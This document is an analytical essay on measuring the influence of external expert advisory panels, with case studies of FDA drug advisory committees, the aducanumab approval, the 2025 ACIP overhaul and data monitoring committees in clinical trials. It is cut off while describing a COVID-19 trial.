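# Do External Scientific Advisory Panels Change Decisions in High-Stakes Technology Consortia?

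## What an advisory panel is and how its influence can be measured

An external advisory panel is a group of people an organisation appoints to advise it but does not employ. Some panels sit for decades, while others disband after one question. Public bodies use them heavily. The World Health Organization had 47 expert advisory panels in 2014, and the US government had 916 federal advisory committees in 2006, according to *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux et al., 2018). Drug companies, internet bodies and technology firms also appoint panels, often for decisions where a mistake could hurt many people.

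Measuring whether a panel changes a company's decisions is difficult because no one can observe what the company would have decided without it. A company can consult its panel on everything, thank it in public, and agree with nearly all of its advice, yet still do exactly what it would have done alone. Anyone who credits a panel with a good decision, or dismisses it as cosmetic, is therefore making a claim about what the company would otherwise have done.

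*Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) treats informing later decisions as the ultimate sign of an effective committee. It also calls the literature on what makes committees effective "sparse and scattered". A few surveys cover many committees, but most of the work consists of case studies and opinion pieces.

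### Influence and legitimation

Hoffman and colleagues define a scientific advisory committee as a group with relevant expertise that advises decision-makers, drawing mainly on research evidence. This excludes research ethics boards, whose advice often rests on something other than science. "External advisory panel" is a broader term that includes the ethics boards some technology companies have set up. The deciding body is whoever makes the decision the panel advises on, such as a board, an agency or a chief executive. It can also be a consortium, through which several companies, sometimes together with governments, decide or act jointly. A panel attached to a consortium can persuade the staff without changing the decision if the member companies hold the votes.

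A panel's influence is the difference between the decision the deciding body makes and the one it would have made without the panel. Legitimation is using a panel to make a decision more acceptable without changing it.

The idea of influence as a difference closely resembles the political theorist Brian Barry's definition of power, which Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss in *Power and Luck*. Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. He distinguished power from luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying. He called the increase in that probability from trying "decisiveness".

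Two invented panels show why the separation matters. Each advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding body already intended what the panel advised | 90 | 60 |
| Deciding body intended the opposite and changed its mind | 0 | 10 |
| Deciding body intended the opposite and went ahead | 10 | 30 |
| Decisions that match the advice | 90 | 70 |
| Decisions the panel changed | 0 | 10 |

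Panel A has the better-looking record but no influence. In Barry's terms, its luck is 0.9 and its decisiveness is zero. Panel B has luck of 0.6 and decisiveness of 0.1, which add up to its agreement rate of 70%. Panel B also won 10 of its 40 disagreements, while Panel A lost all 10 of its own. An outsider usually sees only the fourth row of the table.

Even the bottom row is a crude measure, because a minor wording change to a manual counts the same as a change that keeps a dangerous product off the market. A panel can also influence a decision and make it worse.

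Lukes and Haglund question the word "luck", arguing that a steady match between someone's interests and the outcomes cannot plausibly be chance alone. They are responding to the political scientist Keith Dowding, who described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. By their reasoning, Panel A may agree with the deciding body 90 times out of 100 because that body picked people who already thought as it did. The high agreement rate would then be evidence of the body's power over the panel.

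### Three uses of expert advice

In 1979 Carol Weiss, who had long studied the role of social research in US government, published an article listing seven meanings of "using" research. Three of them also apply to advisory panels. An organisation may want help solving a problem, backing for a choice it has already made, or credibility from the experts' reputation.

Weiss was pessimistic about the problem-solving use of research. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, this use requires a well-defined decision, a question that information can help to resolve, clear findings that arrive while people are still deciding, and no strong opposing political interests. Weiss thought that the decisions research did affect directly were usually low-level and narrow. In the political use, decision-makers have already taken a position that evidence is unlikely to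 change, and they use research to argue for it. The tactical use has little to do with the findings. An agency points to its research to deflect criticism, or gains prestige from its association with well-known researchers.

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) makes a similar threefold division, into instrumental, substantiating and legitimising functions, and offers a theory of when to expect each. Organisations that outsiders judge by their results should tend to use knowledge instrumentally, while those judged by their statements and decisions have more reason to use it for legitimacy. Either kind may seek substantiation when others contest its policy and everyone accepts that evidence should settle the dispute. "Legitimation", as defined above, covers both of Boswell's symbolic functions, substantiating and legitimising, since neither requires the decision to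 change.

Boswell also proposed signs for telling the functions apart, and tested them on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research for immigration policy. If officials wanted the research for problem-solving, its topics and timing should have fitted their work, and policy staff should have been reading it. Some of it came too late. For example, a study of asylum reception systems appeared in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. Officials who ran the network said that it fed into policy, but few of their colleagues had heard of its studies. Boswell chose a case where symbolic use was especially likely, to illustrate that such use happens, so the case does not show how common it is.

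Publicity is the sign that needs the most careful interpretation for panels. Boswell reasons that an organisation seeking legitimacy will advertise its use of advice, while one using advice to improve its work has no particular interest in publicity. That seems right for an organisation promoting its own experts. But publishing a panel's advice also lets outsiders see when the deciding body ignores it, so what publicity indicates depends heavily on who publishes.

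### Four kinds of evidence

People who study lobbying also have trouble measuring influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews three methods they use: comparing what groups wanted with the outcomes, tracing a single decision, and asking the people involved. All three carry over to panels fairly well. Panels sometimes also have a register of recommendations, which can serve as further evidence.

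Agreement rates measure the share of decisions that match the panel's advice, which corresponds to what Dür calls preference attainment. The method can be used across large numbers of decisions, and because it considers only outcomes, it works whether the panel gave its advice in a private phone call or a formal letter. But a decision can match the advice without being influenced by it. For example, the panel and the agency may have read the same data, or public opinion may have pushed them both the same way. Dür concludes that the method is likely to overestimate influence.

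Recording the deciding body's position before the advice arrives partly solves this problem. In a study that Dür describes, Schneider and Baltz did this for 15 legislative proposals from the European Commission. For each interest group, they measured the distance between what the group wanted and the responsible ministry's initial position, then subtracted the distance between what the group wanted and the final national position. By this method, if a company plans two weeks of safety testing, its panel asks for ten, and the company settles on five, the gap shrinks from eight weeks to five and the panel scores three. That score includes any extra testing the company would have added without the panel's advice, and it omits any testing the company put in its first plan because it expected the panel to review it.

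A recommendation register lists each piece of advice and what the deciding body did about it. Readers can see which advice the body refused, and sometimes why, which a percentage would not show. But "accepted" may mean that the body changed course or that it had already planned the step. If the body's own staff fill in the status column, they have an interest in closing entries, and a panel that wants a good score can ask for easy things. Weiss's remark about narrow decisions also applies here, because a body can mark forty small items "done" without changing anything on the main question.

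In a dated trace, a researcher follows one decision from the plan before the advice to the decision after it. Dür calls this process-tracing and gives the example of Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles pointed to the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing of its activity. The method lets a researcher test rival explanations one at a time.

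This method can miss influence exerted behind closed doors, because a strict researcher may find a link missing and wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Researchers also have no agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. An oil companies' forum that Dür discusses fought off a European compensation fund for oil pollution and got decisions moved to the international level. The case study still rated the forum as not particularly influential, because its successes touched only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, and that is the more sensible reading for panels, whose advice is often technical.

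Testimony is the easiest evidence to collect. Members know about conversations that left no written record, and a well-informed witness can consider every channel of influence at once. But witnesses report their perceptions, which their interests can shape. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. Similarly, panel members who resigned in protest have a reason to describe the panel as powerless, while those who stayed have a reason to believe that staying was worthwhile. Executives may want to appear responsive to experts or independent of them.

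Dür recommends combining methods, since process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He admits there is no obvious rule for what to do when they disagree. For a single decision, a good process trace with dated evidence deserves the most weight, because it shows what the body planned before the advice and what it decided afterwards. Agreement rates and registers are better for showing whether that decision was typical.

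### Influence that leaves no record

Sometimes a deciding body drops a plan because it expects the panel to object. This leaves no advice, refusal or register entry. Dür gives an example from lobbying, in which the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform before proposing one. Observers who see little lobbying may conclude that the lobbies are weak, even though they are influential enough not to need to act.

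This can make the statistics misleading. Suppose Panel A's host had quietly dropped five further plans for fear of the panel's reaction. If the host had instead submitted them and overridden the panel's objections, the agreement rate would have been 90 out of 105, or about 86%, rather than 90%. The panel would have changed five decisions, but the only trace would be a slightly higher agreement rate, which a sceptic would take as a sign that the panel defers to its host.

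Anyone can claim this kind of influence for an idle panel, so the claim needs separate evidence, such as an abandoned draft, an internal message that mentions the panel, or an account from staff who had nothing to gain by giving it. Slower effects are even harder to establish. Weiss thought that most social research reached policy by gradually changing how people saw a problem, and a panel may affect the staff who attend its meetings in the same way.

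### Composition, mandate and publication right

A panel's composition bears on its influence. Composition covers who sits on the panel, who chose them and what they stand to lose by objecting. An earlier review of groups that write guidelines, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that membership affects what a group recommends, but found little evidence on the best mix of members. In a separate study, interviews with 35 senior staff at the World Health Organization pointed to three sources of pressure on a committee's independence: the institution that convenes it, the institutions its members come from, and the institution that receives its advice. For many company panels, the company both convenes the panel and receives its advice.

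A panel's mandate sets what the panel may examine, who chooses its questions, and whether it advises or decides. In a delegated decision, the deciding body commits in advance to accept the panel's decision. The two then agree 100% of the time by definition, so the interesting question is which decisions the body was willing to delegate. If the panel only advises, the mandate may include a duty to respond, which requires the deciding body to answer the advice and usually to give reasons if it refuses.

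A publication right lets a panel publish its advice without the deciding body's consent. If the panel lacks this right, the deciding body can release the advice that suits it and withhold the rest. This is close to the selective publicity that Boswell expects when an organisation wants to substantiate a policy.

A consortium's duty to respond to its panel and the panel's right to publish also produce much of the evidence outsiders use to judge influence. A confidential panel may have prevented serious harm without leaving any public evidence of it, so any comparison between panels tends to favour those that work openly.

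The following eight cases come from medicines regulation, drug research, internet infrastructure, cryptography and technology companies, where outsiders can often compare the advice with the decision. Famous failures are overrepresented because reporters and researchers tend to document open conflict, while panels that quietly improve their hosts' decisions rarely make the news.

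## The US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It is a regulator, not a consortium, but no consortium has a comparable record of public votes by outside experts. The FDA's record includes hundreds of these votes, each paired with a decision that anyone can look up.

In 1962 Congress told the FDA to check that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The agency lacked the experts to do this, so it began using advisory committees. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes how outside panels reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations between 1966 and 1970 and judged which ones were effective. The FDA eventually hired the experts it needed but kept the committees. The agency says they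 improve its decisions and "lend credibility to the product review process", so it openly wants them to legitimize its decisions as well as influence them.

### From invitation to vote

In 2023 the FDA had 34 standing advisory committees, 18 of them for human drugs. Agency leaders choose whether to convene one, and staff set the agenda and write the questions. The law rarely requires a meeting. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult a committee or give the company a summary of its reasons for not doing so.

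Most committee members are physicians, researchers or statisticians. Committees usually also include a consumer representative, a patient representative and an industry representative who has no vote. Members get briefing papers two to three weeks before the meeting, and the FDA posts them online at least 48 hours before it. At the public meeting, the company and then agency staff present their cases, and members question both. Private individuals can speak in a session that typically lasts an hour.

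The members then vote simultaneously. Until 2007 they voted aloud, one after another. The FDA's guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), recommends reading each member's name and vote into the public record immediately after the vote. Members can then explain their votes. A chair who wants a vote on a question the agency did not pose should first check with FDA officials. The vote does not bind the agency, which makes the final decision.

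These committees have little need for a right to publish their advice, because they already give it in public. Their weak point is the FDA's duty to respond. Federal law requires the FDA to document its rationale for final decisions on committee recommendations, but Daval and Kesselheim found that it does not routinely explain what it did with the advice. The FDA does not respond to the committee when it refuses to approve a product.

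Control over the questions matters more than it may seem. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the explanations that members of the cancer drugs committee gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Members described fewer than one vote in ten as difficult. They reported difficulty in about 4% of votes on whether the FDA should approve a drug, about 9% of votes on whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and about 19% of votes on whether to withdraw or keep an approved use. One member thought a drug should be approved and hated having to vote on its risks and benefits instead.

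### Two counts of agreement

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. They picked one yes-or-no question per meeting and checked whether the FDA had acted on the answer within a year. The agency went against the recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than the committee had advised.

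Brennan (2019) gives the counts behind those percentages in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The FDA was stricter than its committee 62 times, and 48 of those cases concerned new products. It was more lenient 21 times, and in 12 of those the committee had wanted a safety measure, such as a new warning, that the agency did not adopt within the year. Zhang and colleagues think the FDA's options explain much of this. The agency can ask a company for another study and wait for the result (BioWorld, 2019), which a committee cannot do.

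*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 human drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and follows the decisions until November 2022. Many meetings had no vote on a regulatory question, and the researchers excluded ties and votes that a later meeting replaced. The FDA's action matched 262 of the remaining 298 votes (88%).

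Most of the difference between the two teams' disagreement rates, 22% and 12%, seems to come from how long each team waited for the FDA to act. Of the 48 new products that the FDA held back against its committees' advice in the earlier study, 29 later won approval. Counting those 29 as agreements would cut the disagreements from 83 to 54 out of 376, or about 14%. That correction is one-sided, since a longer wait would also turn up late approvals after negative votes, which would add disagreements. Safety votes show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues, who used a one-year limit, counted 13 of 27 as disagreements, while Daval and colleagues, who had no such limit, counted 3 of 26.

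Zhang and colleagues also included medical devices in their sample, which Daval and colleagues left out. Daval and colleagues treated a committee as favouring approval if it backed the drug for any use in any vote, which makes it easier to count a narrow approval as agreement.

The waiting time even changes which side looks more cautious. Daval and colleagues report results for new drugs at both points:

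| | Approved within a year of the vote | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| After a vote for approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| After a vote against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Gap | 73 points | 63 points |

The right-hand column leaves out eight early votes on drugs that went back to a committee. After one year, the FDA had disagreed with its advisers in 30 cases and been stricter than them in 22. By November 2022, there were 25 disagreements, and the FDA had been more lenient in 20. The table can therefore support either the criticism that the FDA overrides its advisers to approve drugs or the defense that it is more careful than they are, depending on which date is used.

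*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) reports that, in the government's database of federal advisory committees, the FDA fully followed its committees' recommendations 84% of the time and partly followed them another 10%. Agencies enter this data themselves, which could bias it, but the figures are close to the independent counts.

### How much of the agreement could be influence

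The gap in the table gives a rough ceiling on the votes' influence, though none of these rates measures that influence. If the drugs that won their votes were no better than those that lost, and the FDA had no view of its own, the votes would account for the whole gap. Without the negative votes, the FDA would eventually have approved 58 of the 60 drugs that committees voted against, at the 97% rate. It approved 20, so on this extreme assumption the negative votes kept 38 drugs off the market.

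The real number must be smaller, probably much smaller. The committee and the agency look at the same trials, so a drug with weak results is likely to fail both the vote and the agency's own review. Members also read the FDA staff's assessment before they vote, so the agency influences the committee too. If FDA reviewers would have refused 30 of the 40 unapproved drugs whatever the committee said, the votes stopped 10. Nobody knows the right figure, because finding it would take a record of what the reviewers intended before each meeting, and neither research team collected one.

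Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement between the committees and the FDA: the committees persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA organises them to favour the decision it wants. They conclude that the committees play a key role in the agency's decisions, but their data fit all three explanations equally well.

The drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote are more revealing, because the agency clearly did not follow the committee's advice. In a commentary quoted at length in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, argued that the FDA's real question to its committees seems to be "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" If Kanter is right, a negative vote gives the company a list of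 things to fix, and the committee's influence is to delay approval and add to the evidence. Consistent with this, among the drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

Many late approvals may therefore rest on trial results that the committee never saw. The FDA could have reconvened the committee, but it did not do so for any of the 20 drugs approved after only a negative vote. It did hold a second vote on eight other drugs, six of which had lost the first. All eight won the second vote and were then approved. The new data may have been good, and the FDA may also reconvene a committee when it expects a positive vote. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, interprets the pattern as the agency avoiding second meetings to protect its reputation, but the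 vote counts cannot confirm this.

Zhang and colleagues found no link between the FDA's disagreements with its committees and press coverage, public speakers or members' conflicts of interest, but the agency was more likely to go against a committee when its members were divided. In 2019, for example, the committee reviewing the diabetes drug sotagliflozin split 8–8, and the FDA turned the drug down a few months later. A united committee may not itself be harder to ignore, because members are also more likely to agree when the evidence is clear, and the FDA sees the same evidence. A company that appoints a panel can still expect a split vote to leave its executives plenty of room to make their own decision.

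Sometimes the agency also knows more than the committee did. In 2019 the cancer committee voted 8–5 that the FDA should wait for a larger trial before deciding on selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma. The FDA approved the drug anyway. According to MedCity News, the agency had also seen confidential early data from the independent board monitoring the larger trial.

A committee can matter in ways that a study of votes and approvals would miss. Daval and Kesselheim cite the political scientist Susan Moffitt's work on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). Two committee meetings led to the first reports in the popular press that the drug might harm the heart, before the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004.

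### Who votes, and what sways them

Many of the best experts on a drug have worked for the company that makes it or for its rivals. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Members stepped aside from a meeting in only 1% of their appearances.

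Financial conflicts of interest were only weakly linked to votes. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Oddly, this effect came from ties to competing companies, and the researchers found no significant difference for ties to the drug's own maker. When they excluded every member with a conflict and recounted the votes, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome did not change at any meeting.

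That finding is reassuring, but it covers only 76 meetings, and a well-known counterexample came just after the study period. In 2005 a committee reviewed the risks of three painkillers in the same class as rofecoxib. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

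A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 and found bias in a narrower group. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. That would raise a 50% chance of a yes vote to 60%. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the maker had almost five times the odds, which would raise 50% to about 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members with none. Ties to several firms seem less of a problem than ties to one, though this is a correlation, and companies may recruit advisers who already like their products.

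In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant negative link when they used a broader one. Together, these studies suggest that excluding everyone with an industry tie would change few outcomes. The members most worth excluding are those with ties only to the company whose product is under review.

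The FDA focuses less on lay members in its rules. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped fund. At 11%, the funders included the company whose drug was under review. They did not test whether these ties changed any votes.

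The agency also chooses many of the voters meeting by meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half the participants in 88 meetings were temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for their expertise on the topic. If the FDA were stacking its committees, temporary members should agree with it more often than permanent ones. Temporary members did agree more often (87.5% versus 80.7%), but a gap that small could easily be chance.

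Members can also sway one another. Under the old system they voted in turn, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used a statistical model of the switch to simultaneous voting to estimate this effect. They estimated that about half the members were willing to vote against their own judgement if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the votes cast in sequence went against the voter's own judgement for this reason. Temporary members were more prone to this than permanent ones.

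*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study of 563 meetings, suggests that the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting also changed the discussion before the vote. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old system and 26% under the new one. After the switch, discussions covered more topics, members asked each other more of their questions, and speaking time was more equal. Once the researchers accounted for the wider discussion, the direct effect of the voting method was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that members who can't wait to hear their colleagues' votes have more reason to ask for their views first. Drugs recommended under the new system were also less likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA changed in other ways over those years.

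Discussion itself appears to improve committees' recommendations. Canen and Iaryczower modelled meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that cutting the time for questions would generally make recommendations much less accurate. Replacing the members with government scientists or researchers from top institutions had no consistent benefit. Lengthening meetings may therefore improve a panel more than recruiting more prominent members.

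### Aducanumab

The best-documented override is the FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Only one of Biogen's two large trials, Study 302, suggested that the drug slowed patients' decline. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

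On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug through accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on a proxy for benefit to patients, in this case the drug's clearing of amyloid plaques from the brain. Three experts then resigned from the committee over the decision, WHYY reported in *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor and a co-author of the Daval studies. In his resignation letter, which McKnight's Senior Living quoted, he wrote that the FDA was "not presently capable" of properly integrating the committee's recommendations into its decisions.

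Unlike the large studies, this case includes evidence of where the agency stood before the vote. Staff of two House committees investigated for 18 months and reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and worked together on the briefing document for the advisory committee. According to Axios's summary of the findings, *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022), that document did not adequately reflect disagreements within the FDA about the drug.

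Senior FDA staff very likely wanted to approve aducanumab and hoped the committee would agree. The members voted no despite a slanted briefing, which counts against the idea that the agency can simply arrange the advice it wants. The FDA approved the drug anyway, so the committee had no influence on the approval decision itself.

The committee's vote may have influenced the route to approval. The FDA had spent months considering the drug for ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence that a drug works, and the committee had just rejected that evidence. The agency switched to accelerated approval late in the process and never put that option to the committee. If the vote forced the switch, it also meant Biogen had to run a further trial to confirm the drug's benefit, a condition of accelerated approval. But doubts among the FDA's own staff could also have caused the switch.

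The committee's rejection was also public, so others could act on it. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) opened their investigation within weeks of the approval. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, later restricted coverage of the drug, which Axios says effectively ended its commercial prospects. Medicare's officials also had the trial data, so nobody can say how much the vote influenced them, but the same advice from a confidential panel could not have reached them.

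### Fewer meetings and new kinds of panel

The FDA now refers far fewer decisions to its drug advisory committees, which gives them fewer chances to influence the agency. Daval and colleagues counted 50 human drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2011, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. The FDA's agreement with the committees' advice stayed roughly constant throughout, so the agreement rate alone does not reflect this decline.

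The pandemic may explain part of the fall, although online meetings are easier to arrange. The agency may also have become choosier about which drugs need a committee. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs, arguing that they were less necessary now that it was publishing its letters refusing drugs. Those letters let outsiders see the agency's reasoning but do not give them a say before the decision.

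In May 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, began convening a looser kind of panel, called "expert panels", on subjects such as talc, antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. The agency picked the speakers without the usual public nominations, and the panels did not vote. Several speakers on the hormone panel wanted the FDA to remove its most serious warnings from hormone products, and in November 2025 the agency announced that it would. Makary had already argued in a 2024 book, published before he took office, that fears about hormone therapy were overblown. Because he had already taken this position and his agency chose the speakers, the agreement between panel and agency is very weak evidence that the panel influenced the decision.

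An older committee at another agency changed even more abruptly. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and its recommendations affect what insurers must cover. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee had too many conflicts of interest. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them known critics of vaccines or of pandemic policy. One of the eight withdrew before the first meeting.

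Later that month the new committee voted 5–1, with one abstention, to recommend only flu vaccines free of thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. Kennedy, who had edited a 2014 book calling for thimerosal's removal from vaccines, accepted the recommendation in July. In September, with more new members, the committee advised against the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four, who would get the chickenpox vaccine separately. It also said Covid vaccination should be an individual decision. In December it voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus. The CDC adopted these recommendations too.

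The new ACIP's high agreement rate seems to overstate its influence, at least on thimerosal, because the health secretary had already held the same view for more than a decade before choosing the members who recommended it. The committee may have had more influence on the details of the hepatitis B advice, but its published votes are not enough to tell.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new appointments in federal court. Then, in January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children without first having the committee Kennedy had appointed vote on the new schedule.

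## Data monitoring committees in drug trials

A data monitoring committee, which many trials call a data and safety monitoring board, works in private while a trial is still running. It can recommend stopping the trial before more patients take a harmful or useless drug. It typically has two to six members, mostly clinicians, with at least one statistician. An FDA advisory committee, by contrast, votes in public on a drug, usually after its main trials have finished.

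In many drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) do not know who is getting the new drug. The data monitoring committee sees "unblinded" results, which are broken down by treatment group, and it is often the only body that does. After each review it recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of guidance from 2006, traces the idea to a 1967 report by advisers to the US National Heart Institute. The advisers reasoned that someone had to watch the accumulating results to protect patients, but that the people running a trial could not be fully objective about them. Drug companies began using the committees more widely in the 1990s. According to *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015), a report from the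 public–private Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, 25% of industry-sponsored phase 2 and 3 trials used them between 2007 and 2013, compared with 50% of other trials in those phases.

### How a committee works

The sponsor appoints and pays the committee's members. Under the FDA's draft guidance, they should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people with strong known views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. In practice, members tend to be found through recommendations or earlier committee work. In CTTI's survey, 92% of members said they had never had formal training for the role.

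The committee and sponsor then agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It sets out what the committee will examine, when it will meet, who may attend and what it may recommend. Either can draft it. The DAMOCLES Study Group, a research group on trial monitoring, published a widely used template in 2005.

Committee meetings have an open and a closed session. Company staff and investigators may join the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and dropout rates. Only committee members and the statistician who prepared the analysis should attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. If the committee wants a change to the trial, it should give the sponsor its reasons and only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

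The stopping rules need to be fixed in advance because looking at results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. One standard correction, Pocock's, requires a p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect) below about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a limit of about 0.000005 at the first look and relaxes it to about 0.041 at the last. Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but O'Brien–Fleming makes it very hard to declare success early.

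Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They can also stop it for futility, when the drug is very unlikely to succeed even if the trial runs to the end. Some rules are simple enough for anyone to apply. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a bowel cancer trial, schedules the first check after 80 patients. The trial stops at that point if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group have had complete surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the control group.

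Stopping a trial without a careful procedure also causes problems. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, criticises the decision to end an Alzheimer's prevention trial early, which he says left data that nobody can reliably interpret.

Data monitoring committees give advice, but the sponsor makes the final decision. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 charters with the DAMOCLES template, and all 13 made the committee purely advisory. Only three required the sponsor or trial leadership to respond by a deadline. Two covered disagreements between the committee and the trial's leaders. One of these provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband but barred members from making any public announcement about its advice.

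Some trials give the sponsor a stronger duty to respond to the monitoring committee's advice. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the protocol for a Dutch trial in teenagers with bowel disease, requires the sponsor to send the advice to the medical ethics committee, with reasons, if it decides not to follow it fully. The advice stays confidential, but the ethics committee, which is outside the trial, learns about the refusal.

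### No reliable acceptance rate

There is no good figure for how often sponsors follow data monitoring committees' recommendations. One of the main sources on how the committees work is a survey by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which drew 143 responses, including 76 from committee members and 52 from people at sponsors. CTTI also held six focus groups. The published results cover charters, training and members' duties, but not how often sponsors accept recommendations.

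At the 2015 meeting, attendees said that little information on committee practice was public, probably because confidentiality continues after a trial ends. Some worried that if a sponsor ignored a committee's decision, regulators would never know.

Data monitoring committee charters are hard to obtain. Eckstein and colleagues requested the charters for 18 published COVID-19 trials from their authors and received four. A second round of requests, for nine trials, produced one more. Three others came from lawsuits, and five were supplements to published papers. With these 13 charters, the researchers could describe what charters contain but could not say how common any clause is.

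Data monitoring committees most often recommend that a trial continue as designed, which the sponsor already planned to do, so an overall acceptance rate would show little about their influence. A more useful figure would be how often sponsors accept recommendations to stop or change a trial, but no one seems to have collected it.

Trial registries provide only weak evidence on whether data monitoring committees change decisions. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 5,529 trials, or 39.7%, reported having a committee. The share was 45.9% among trials that stopped early and 37.9% among those that finished. Committees may have caused some of the early stops, but sponsors also appoint them for riskier trials, which are more likely to have problems anyway.

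### Two COVID-19 trials

Individual cases are more informative because a trial's protocol records what the sponsor planned before it got the advice. In April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health launched ACTIV, a partnership of government agencies and drug companies to test COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. One of its trials, ACTIV-3, gave hospital patients either a placebo or bamlanivimab, an Eli Lilly antibody, alongside usual care. The plan was to check about 300 patients five days after treatment and expand the trial to about 1,000 if the results looked promising.

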